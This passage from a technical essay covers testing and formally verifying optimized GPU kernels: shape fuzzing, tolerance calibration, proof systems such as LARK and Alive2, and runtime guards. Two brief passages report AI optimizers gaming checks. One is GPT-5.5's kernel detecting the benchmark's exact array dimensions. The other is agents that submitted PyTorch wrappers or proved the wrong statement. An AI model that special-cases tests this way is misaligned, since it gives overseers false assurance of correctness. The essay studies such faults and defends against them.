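Variation can also reduce performance, because an optimization that must work under many conditions can't exploit the specifics of one. In the lung simulation SIMCoV, for example, making the evolved version work on a larger grid reduced its gain from 20% to 14%. The loss can be larger for GPU kernels, because a search that varied the number of channels would reject the fast kernel built for exactly 64. It therefore makes sense to vary only the conditions that will vary in use and to record the others as preconditions.

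### Generating shapes from an operator's description

After a search finishes, testers can vary the conditions to find ones under which its result fails. One way is fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. Random array shapes are mostly useless for fuzzing GPU kernels, because the input arrays must have compatible shapes. To multiply two matrices, for example, the first must have as many columns as the second has rows.

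Dipankar Sarkar's fuzzer, presented in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, starts from a short description of each operation. For matrix multiplication, the description gives the input sizes as *M* by *K* and *K* by *N* and lists possible values for each letter. The fuzzer picks one value per letter, so every combination is valid. The lists deliberately mix ordinary and awkward sizes, such as 1, 3, 7, 256 and 1,025. A reference program computes the answer with 64-bit numbers and rounds it to the kernel's format for comparison.

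Sarkar tested the fuzzer on 24 kernels in June 2026. Fifteen were correct, and nine contained faults he had inserted, modeled on mistakes that language models are known to make. With 30 runs for each kernel and number format, the fuzzer caught all nine faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. After he added a correct and a faulty version of another operation, the verdicts were the same on five types of GPU.

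One of the faults is in a softmax kernel that processes each row in a block whose size is a power of two, so a row of three numbers leaves one place empty. A correct kernel fills that place with minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. The faulty kernel fills it with 0, whose exponential is 1. For the row 0, 0, 0, it therefore divides by 4 instead of 3 and returns 0.25 for each number instead of 0.33. A row of 256 numbers leaves no empty places, so the fault has no effect.

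Sarkar chose how many faulty kernels to include, so the perfect score does not show how often real kernels are faulty. It also does not show how many real faults the fuzzer would miss. Even if the nine had been a random sample of real faults, catching all of them would only show with 95% confidence that the fuzzer misses fewer than 28% of such faults. Sarkar says that the result concerns kinds of faults, not the error rate of any language model.

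Some of the nine are also poor examples of faults that depend on shape. According to the paper, all nine passed a conventional check at one fixed shape. One of them leaves out a factor of 0.5 in the GELU function, which doubles every result. For an input of 1, it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84, and KernelBench's tolerance of 0.0001 would catch that. Sarkar says it passed because the conventional check's tolerance was wider than the error, so a sensible tolerance would have caught it without any new shapes.

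### Which inputs find which faults

A second experiment separates these effects. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, kept the kernels and tolerances the same and changed only the inputs. He ran ten faulty and 16 correct kernels eight times with each of seven kinds of input, five of which are shown here:

| Test inputs | Faulty runs caught | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
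| Ordinary sizes: 128, 256, 512 | 64% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes | 71% | 0% |
| Small, awkward sizes: 1, 3, 7 | 78% | 0% |
| Mixed sizes, with some values replaced by NaN, infinity or 0 | 94% | 73% |
| Mixed sizes, with very small, very large and non-finite values | 99% | 94% |

The last two rows are less impressive than they look because the checking program rejected any output that contained a NaN, even if the reference returned a NaN in the same place. It therefore rejected most correct kernels, and it may have rejected many faulty ones for the same reason rather than for their faults.

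Five of the faults, including the one in GELU, showed up in every run whatever the inputs. The two softmax faults never showed up at the ordinary sizes. At the small sizes, one showed up in every run and the other in 62% of runs, probably because a row of length 1 exactly fills a block of one, so only two of the three small sizes leave an empty place.

Small sizes can also hide a fault. One kernel for attention, an operation in language models, omits the division by the square root of the vector length *D*. The omission has no effect when *D* is 1 and little effect when *D* is small. The small sizes exposed the fault in 25% of runs and the mixed sizes in 50%. A tester who doesn't know the fault in advance therefore needs both small and large sizes.

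### Setting the tolerance

The right shape is no help if the tolerance is too wide. With the faulty softmax kernel, a row of three equal numbers gives these results:

| Row | Correct output | Faulty output | Error | Tolerance 0.02 | Tolerance 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.3333 | 0.2500 | 0.08 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0.3333 | 0.3326 | 0.0007 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.3333 | 0.3333 | 0.000005 | Accepted | Accepted |

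The larger tolerance is the one Sarkar had originally chosen by hand for softmax in 16-bit format. The smaller one comes from a calibration that Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, carried out for each operation and number format:

1. Run a correct kernel many times and record the largest error in each run.
2. Find the value that 95% of these errors don't exceed.
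3. Multiply it by 1.5 and use the result as the tolerance for every kernel of that kind.

Most of the hand-set tolerances were far too wide. The one for attention in 16-bit format shrank by a factor of 2,184. Across seven faulty kernels, the check detected the fault in 82.4% of runs (2,034 of 2,467), up from 73.2% (1,805). Detection improved most for the softmax fault, from 28% to 66% in 16-bit format.

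The change also caused 20 false alarms in 1,882 runs of correct kernels (1.1%), where there had been none. They were concentrated in a few operations, including softmax in 16-bit format. Neighboring 16-bit numbers around 0.33 are 0.00024 apart, so a correct kernel that rounds one output differently exceeds a tolerance of 0.00002. Sarkar suggests a tolerance that grows with the size of the output, which would avoid this. Even a low rate of false alarms matters because a kernel usually has to pass many runs. If false alarms occurred at random, a rate of 1.1% would make about 27% of correct kernels fail at least one of 30 runs. The rate on new runs could be higher, because Sarkar set the tolerances and counted the false alarms on the same runs, all on one GPU model.

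Calibration needs a kernel known to be correct. Shah and Shrestha prefer their formula for rounding error because it works for an operation they have never seen. They also point out that no tolerance, however tight, detects a lost NaN, an output that changes between runs or two results that share memory. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) derives the permitted error from where a kernel rounds and which formats it rounds to. A single tolerance wide enough for the hardest inputs can be too wide for the others, so this method calculates a bound for each computation.

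### From a failure to a condition

A failing test gives a single point outside the validity condition *V*. To find out which part of the test matters, one can change one factor at a time. Take the kernel described earlier that looks for the largest number in a row, works in blocks of four and fills empty places with zeros:

| Run | Length | Values | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure | 10 | All negative | 16-bit | Wrong |
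| New length | 8 | All negative | 16-bit | Right |
| New values | 10 | All positive | 16-bit | Right |
| New format | 10 | All negative | 32-bit | Wrong |

Three extra runs show that the length and the values both matter and that the format doesn't. Starting from a passing run with eight positive numbers would not have shown this, because the kernel still works after any single change. But if either of two factors alone can break a kernel, undoing one leaves it broken, so starting from a passing run works better. A careful tester therefore tries both starting points, a failing run and a passing one.

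The next step is to find the boundary by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint between a value that works and one that fails. The kernel is wrong if the largest number in the row is −5 and right if it is 5. It is right at 0, wrong at −2.5 and wrong at −1.25, and further steps get closer to 0. Bisecting a range of a million whole numbers takes only about 20 steps.

Bisection assumes, however, that there is only one boundary, and the row length has several. The kernel gives wrong results at lengths 3 and 9 but correct ones at 8 and 12, so bisecting between 8 and 10 wrongly suggests that it works for rows of up to eight numbers. One has to try several other lengths to notice that multiples of four work, and then test that guess on new ones. A tool like Alive-Infer could search for such a rule in the list of passing and failing lengths, but without a solver nobody can be sure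 that the rule holds for other lengths.

Sarkar's fuzzer automates part of this by reducing each failure to the smallest shape that still fails. It reduced the softmax fault to a single row of three 16-bit numbers, which strongly suggests that the empty place causes it. It reduced the GELU fault to an array of two numbers, which doesn't help because that kernel fails at almost any shape. The paper also reports that a faulty matrix multiplication fails when *K* is greater than 1. The kernel overwrites its running total instead of adding to it, which does no harm when there is only one product.

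### Factors that nobody varies

All of these methods require someone to name the factor to vary. Thompson's list included electronic surroundings, which would have covered the evolved "oscillator" that picked up a signal from a nearby computer. Someone who thought only of temperature and voltage could have tested that circuit for months without discovering that it relied on the computer's signal.

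A factor can also stay fixed when the tester believes it is varying. Sarkar's fuzzer can generate arrays with gaps between the rows in memory. But the program that passes them to the kernels first packs each array into one continuous block, so none of the kernels received an array with gaps. Sarkar reports this, but a tester who hadn't noticed it would have concluded that memory layout doesn't matter.

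Some faults appear only when the values in an array have a precise relationship to one another, such as two entries being exactly equal. Random tests almost never generate such values, even though the tester may know that they matter. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 AI-written CUDA kernels that had all passed random tests. Their tool, which checks one position in the output for all possible inputs, found 600 of them (8.6%) to be faulty. Because these were real generated kernels, the result gives a fault rate, which Sarkar's nine faults do not, though the rate leaves out any faults the tool missed.

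A language model could help by reading the code and suggesting factors to vary. If a loop always runs 64 times, the model could suggest varying the number of channels, and if a synchronization call is missing, it could suggest trying another processor. This is safer than using a model to decide whether a kernel is correct, as Lange and colleagues do in their system, because a poor suggestion only wastes a few tests, while a wrong approval lets a fault through. LPG divides the work in a similar way, but it can use a solver to detect when a precondition is too weak, whereas no test can show that a model's list of factors is complete.

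### When the optimizer learns the results

A hidden test is useful because the search can't adapt to it. If the optimizer receives the result and tries again, the hidden conditions gradually become part of the tested conditions *T*. Each new attempt also gives a faulty kernel another chance to pass by luck.

Detailed feedback speeds this up. An optimizer told that its ReLU kernel failed on negative numbers can pass the next time either by writing a proper ReLU or by writing code that detects the hidden test and behaves correctly only there, much as GPT-5.5's kernel checked for the exact dimensions of the benchmark's array.

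Superoptimizers feed every counterexample back into the search, which does no harm because a solver still checks the final candidate on all inputs. A tester without a solver can generate fresh inputs for every attempt so that the optimizer can't memorize them, but a kernel that is correct only within the range of those inputs will still pass. The final check therefore has to use conditions that were not part of the search, such as a larger grid or a different chip. Those conditions can serve as a final check only once, because sending a failed kernel back to the optimizer reveals something about them.

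## Proving equivalence and checking conditions at run time

Unlike a hidden test, a proof keeps its value after the optimizer has learned from it, because it covers every input its model describes and repeated attempts don't help a faulty kernel pass. When an optimized version is correct only under some condition, a guard checks that condition each time the program runs.

### How a proof exposes a condition

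Take the kernel that replaced max(*x*, 0) with *x*. The claim to prove is that *x* = max(*x*, 0) for every number *x*, and the proof has two cases:

- If *x* ≥ 0, the maximum is *x*, so the two sides agree.
- If *x* < 0, the maximum is 0, so one would have to show that *x* = 0, which is false.

The proof cannot be completed for the second case. Somebody can then either repair the kernel or weaken the claim to "for every *x* ≥ 0, *x* = max(*x*, 0)", which is easy to prove. Weakening the claim doesn't change the kernel, but it makes the condition a hypothesis of the theorem, where users can read it.

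A missing hypothesis blocks the proof even if the kernel works. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) describes a matrix multiplication by Claude Opus 5 that never read outside its arrays. The verifier rejected it because the array lengths were not stated. The model added the lengths and left the computation unchanged.

Hypotheses can also be too strong. A theorem that assumes both *x* > 0 and *x* < 0 is true of any kernel, because no input satisfies both assumptions. LARK, a system that proves GPU kernels correct, therefore includes a proof that its standard hypotheses can be satisfied for every input.

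### Checking each compilation

LLVM has millions of lines of code, too many to prove correct as a whole. Translation validation instead checks each compilation separately. A validator compares the code before and after an optimization, and either proves the change correct or returns an input on which the optimized code behaves incorrectly. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) presents such a validator for LLVM. LPG later used this validator to check its proposed rules.

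Like its predecessor Alive, Alive2 requires refinement rather than equality: the new code must match the old wherever the old code has a definite result. Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, give the example of two functions that divide *x* by *y*:

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 2, *x* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First function | Undefined | 5 |
| Second function | 8888 | 5 |

A compiler may replace the first function with the second but not the reverse, because a caller of the second function can rely on getting 8888.

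The researchers ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite of about 22,000 files and reported 47 new bugs, 28 of which had been fixed by the time of the paper. LLVM had been passing these tests, many of which check only a rough feature of the output, such as whether a shift has replaced a division. Alive2 checks whether the shift gives the right answer for every input.

Some of the bugs arose because developers disagreed about LLVM's rules. LLVM's "select" instruction picks one of two values. The documentation was vague about how it treats poison, which is the result of an operation when a condition the compiler was told to assume doesn't hold. Lopes and colleagues counted at least five possible rules, and different parts of the compiler followed different ones. Parts that were each correct under their own rule could together produce a wrong program. A validator needs a single rule, so the researchers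 had to get the developers to agree on one.

Alive2 also has limits. It follows loops only for a fixed number of rounds, checks one number width at a time, and times out when its solver takes too long. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses these limits with Trivet, in which a language model writes a proof and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects it. The model may not change the theorem. On 148 rewrites, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones, including ten on which Alive2 had timed out, and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. However, it handles only a restricted class of loops.

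### Four systems for GPU kernels

Proving a GPU kernel correct is harder, because the reference program is in another language and thousands of threads run at once. The proof has to rule out data races, in which two threads access the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it.

Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, add proofs to finished CUDA kernels. Martínez and Sorensen had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language in which the proof is part of the program, and then translated them into CUDA. Browne and colleagues and LARK both use Lean:

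| System | Kernels attempted | Proved | Arithmetic in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | KernelBench's 100 single operations | 74% free of memory errors and races, 14% equivalent to the reference | Integers or real numbers |
| Kuiper | The same 100 | All 100 | Floating-point for the simplest operations, real numbers for the rest |
| Browne and colleagues | 30 KernelBench tasks | 22 with Claude Opus 5, 11 with GPT-5.6 Terra | 32-bit floating-point |
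| LARK | 12 single operations | 9 or 10 with GLM 5.3, depending on the language | Real numbers |
| LARK | 5 combined operations | 5 with Claude Opus 5.5, 1 with GLM 5.3 | Real numbers |
| LARK | 10 kernels from production software | 9 | Real numbers |

The unproved kernels are not necessarily wrong, because LARK failed on its generated kernels only when a proof ran out of attempts or money. The two weakest models proved only three of the same 12 operations. GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, cost about $73 per proved kernel. Kuiper's perfect score also reflects a different task, since its agents could choose a simple kernel that was easy to prove, and people helped with the harder ones. Most of Kuiper's kernels are slower than they could be.

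Language models write the proofs in all four systems, and a checker decides whether to accept them. A model can still pass the checker by proving the wrong statement, so it matters who writes the specification. In ProofWright, fixed software translates the PyTorch reference, but the model describes what the CUDA kernel computes and infers the kernel's preconditions. A person must check one step that links the proof to the kernel. In Kuiper, the agents write the specifications and a person reviews them. Some early agents submitted wrappers that just called PyTorch.

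Browne and colleagues avoid this by having fixed programs translate both the reference and the kernel into Lean. These programs support only part of CUDA, and the 30 tasks come from that part. Lean then compares the reference with a version of the kernel that runs its threads in sequence, while a separate verifier, VerCors, checks for races. Users have to trust the translation programs and the solvers. With Claude Opus 5, Lean accepted a kernel for all 30 tasks, but VerCors accepted one for only 23.

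In LARK, the task specifies the theorem before anyone writes a kernel. The theorem assumes particular array sizes, arrays that don't overlap and a suitable memory alignment, so a certificate for rows of 16,384 numbers covers no other length. LARK's developers also compared their formal description of each instruction with a real GPU and found they had defined one instruction as *e*ˣ when the hardware computes 2ˣ. That error would have made every proof about the instruction worthless.

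LARK still relies on several unproved assumptions. An agent writes the formal version of the PyTorch reference, and only tests compare it with the original. The formal model has unlimited memory, so a proved kernel could still write past the end of a real array. For nine of the ten production kernels, the proof covers a version with a slightly different meaning, such as one that reads a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

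As a check, the developers made 42 broken kernels, each by changing one thing in a proved kernel, such as a loop bound or a barrier. LARK rejected all 42.

### A sigmoid kernel that needs three threads per block

Chatterjee and colleagues describe a kernel written by GPT-4.1 that passed repeated tests but can have a data race. The kernel applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), to an array of *N* numbers. Each thread handles four neighbouring numbers, which leaves up to three numbers at the end of the array. The first thread of every block then tries to process these leftovers, but the higher its block's number, the later in the array it starts.

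For *N* = 11, the regular threads handle positions 0 to 7. The leftover positions are 8, 9 and 10, and the blocks write to them as follows:

| Threads per block | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Race? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 9, 10 | 9, 10 | 10 | yes |
| 2 | 8, 9, 10 | 10 | None | yes |
| 3 or more | 8, 9, 10 | None | None | no |

VerCors looks for races by means of permissions. Each memory location has one full permission, which threads can split up for reading, but a thread needs all of it to write. The verifier must therefore show that no two threads write to the same place. If *B* is the number of threads per block and *r* the number of leftovers, block *b* starts *b* · *B* places after the first leftover. Blocks 1, 2 and so on stay clear of the leftovers only if

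*b* · *B* ≥ *r* for every *b* ≥ 1

This is true whenever *B* ≥ *r*. Since *r* is at most 3, three threads per block are enough. Without an assumption about *B* or *N*, the proof fails.

Chatterjee and colleagues write that the race arises only if *N* is not a multiple of 4, but it also requires blocks of one or two threads. CUDA programs commonly use blocks of 256 threads, and no test could trigger the race at that size. ProofWright's agent often adds the precondition that a block has exactly 256 threads, to make the proof easier. This precondition rules out the race and documents the requirement for anyone who changes the block size.

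The race may also be harmless, because the colliding threads all write the same value. But if the kernel overwrites its input, a second thread may apply the function to the first thread's result, so an input of 2 gives 0.71 instead of 0.88.

### What a proof over the real numbers misses

ProofWright's agent also proved that (*x* + |*x*|)/2 computes ReLU. The proof uses integers of unlimited size, for which the claim is true. In a computer's arithmetic it isn't:

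| Arithmetic | *x* | max(*x*, 0) | (*x* + abs(*x*))/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited integers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Eight-bit integers that wrap | 100 | 100 | −28 |
| 32-bit floating-point | 2 · 10³⁸ | 2 · 10³⁸ | Infinity |
| 32-bit floating-point | −Infinity | 0 | NaN |

In the third row, the sum exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 · 10³⁸. The theorem holds only if the addition never overflows, a condition that is hidden because the model of arithmetic has no overflow.

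Browne and colleagues found smaller faults of this kind by using 32-bit arithmetic in the proof. Claude Opus 5 wrote a ReLU that returns 0 if *y* < 0 and *y* otherwise. Negative zero is not less than zero, so the kernel returns −0 where the reference returns +0. A test with a tolerance would accept this even if it tried −0 as an input, because −0 and +0 differ by zero. In a softmax kernel, GPT-5.6 Terra used a library function for the maximum that drops NaNs. Lean rejected all five of the model's attempts.

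Exact floating-point proofs don't work for a fast kernel that reorders a sum, because it rounds differently from its reference. Kuiper's proofs for sums therefore require only that the result approximate the real-number answer to some unspecified degree. The textbook matrix multiplication that differed from PyTorch by 53.5 and the careful version that differed by 0.03 both meet this requirement. Neither kind of proof provides an error bound, and LARK leaves rounding to an ordinary test.

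Functions such as *e*ˣ are also difficult because processors may round them differently. Browne and colleagues treat the exponential as an unknown function that the reference and the kernel both call. They state that their proof assumes both call the same routine, which is reasonable on a single GPU but may be false if the reference runs on a CPU. The proof failed when GPT-5.6 Terra replaced the exponential with a faster, less accurate version.

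### A fast version behind a guard

A guard can make a conditionally correct kernel safe to use. For GPT-5.5's 64-channel kernel, a guarded function would work like this:

1. Read the number of channels and the number format from the array's description.
2. If there are 64 channels of 32-bit numbers, run the fast kernel.
3. Otherwise, run the general version.

The check takes a few comparisons, however large the array is. Let *t*_check, *t*_fast and *t*_general be the times for the check and the two versions, and *p* the share of calls that meet the condition. The guarded function is faster on average if

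*t*_check < *p* · (*t*_general − *t*_fast)

If the check takes 1 microsecond, the faster version 5 milliseconds and the slower version 10 milliseconds, the guard saves time overall when more than 0.02% of calls have the right shape.

A guard works well with a proof. The proof shows that the fast version is correct under its condition, and the guard ensures that the condition holds. One production kernel that LARK verified, from the language-model software vLLM, originally checked at run time whether its data was suitably aligned in memory. LARK's developers removed the check, kept only the path for aligned data, and made alignment a hypothesis of the theorem. Someone who copied the proved kernel back into vLLM without restoring the check would turn that hypothesis into a hidden condition.

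PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, generates guards automatically. While compiling a function, it records facts it relies on, such as the shapes and number formats of the arrays. It checks these facts on later calls and compiles another version if they no longer hold. The guards mostly concern an array's description rather than the numbers in it, so they wouldn't protect a user from a handwritten kernel that needs positive inputs. They also can't help if the compiler relies on a fact without recording it.

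### Returning to unoptimized code

Checking a condition once at the start isn't enough if it can become false while the function runs. This is a common problem in languages such as JavaScript, where a variable can hold a number now and text later. In one JavaScript loop that shifts the elements of an array, each iteration takes 210 instructions without optimization but 13 if the compiler assumes it is working with integers. Compilers make such assumptions despite this risk. When one fails, they return to slower code, a step called deoptimization.

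Flückiger, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Correctness of Speculative Optimizations with Dynamic Deoptimization*, give a formal account of this. They define a small language with an instruction called "assume", which contains:

- a predicate that has to be true,
- the place in a less optimized version where execution continues if it is false,
- and a recipe for rebuilding the variables that the other version expects.

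One of their examples computes the size of an array *x* that stores its length in its first element. The original version sets a variable *el* to 32, returns 0 if *x* is empty ("nil"), and otherwise returns the length times *el*. The optimized version assumes that *x* is not nil, so it needs neither the test nor the variable:

| | Length 5 | *x* = nil |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate *x* ≠ nil | True | False |
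| Next step | Multiply 5 by 32 | Set *el* back to 32 and go to the original version's test |
| Result | 160 | 0 |

An ordinary "if" would also catch the nil case, but the optimizer would have to consider both branches in all the code that follows. With "assume", it can ignore the slow path.

Flückiger and colleagues require all versions of a function to behave identically. They also require that switching back to a less optimized version be correct even when the predicate is true. Suppose an optimized version prints *x*, but its recipe for switching back would set *x* to 42. This does no harm as long as the predicate never fails. But if the compiler later adds a second predicate to the same instruction and it fails, the program wrongly prints 42. The second rule prevents this, so a compiler can add assumptions without rechecking the switch. The researchers prove several standard optimizations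 correct under these rules.

Some conditions don't need a check on every call. Java systems often assume that no class overrides a certain method, and they discard the affected code if they load a class that does. This adds no overhead to the optimized code, but it works only because the Java system itself loads every class and so always detects the change.

### Temperature and secret schedulers

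A guard is practical only if the program can check its condition quickly, while a proof can use a condition only if the model includes the relevant fact. Some conditions meet only one of these requirements. For example, a theorem can easily state that all inputs are positive, but checking this at run time is slow. Free memory is easy to check at run time, but LARK's model doesn't include it.

Neither a proof nor a run-time check can account for chip temperature without information about the hardware. With a sensor, a device could switch from Thompson's evolved circuit to a conventional one whenever the chip left the range of about 26 to 36 °C in which the circuit had evolved. But that range comes from measurements on one chip, and another chip might need a different one. A proof would need a guarantee from the manufacturer, such as a maximum signal delay at every permitted temperature. Designers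 of clocked circuits have such guarantees, but these don't cover the effects that Thompson's circuit seems to exploit.

The synchronization call that GEVO deleted raises the same difficulty, because the design of Nvidia's scheduler is secret. A guard could check the processor's model number, but nobody outside Nvidia knows which models the deletion is safe on. Checking that the threads are in step wouldn't help either, since they could separate at the next instruction.

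A proof can at least avoid assuming that the scheduler runs threads in a favorable order. LARK's developers describe a matrix multiplication kernel of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier, so a thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. If all the threads on a given GPU happen to finish reading first, the kernel passes every test. Nvidia's rules for PTX, the low-level language the kernel is written in, don't guarantee that order. LARK therefore rejects the kernel and reports two conflicting threads and the memory location where they conflict.

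This strictness also affects kernels that give the right answer. LARK rejected only one production kernel, a softmax from the llm.c project, in which a thread reads a value that another thread may be writing, then discards what it read. Changing one line removed the race, and LARK proved the new version. GEVO's deletion can't be repaired this way, because restoring the call would lose the 4% gain. If Nvidia guaranteed the order in which the threads run, a proof could use that guarantee as a hypothesis, and the call could stay deleted.
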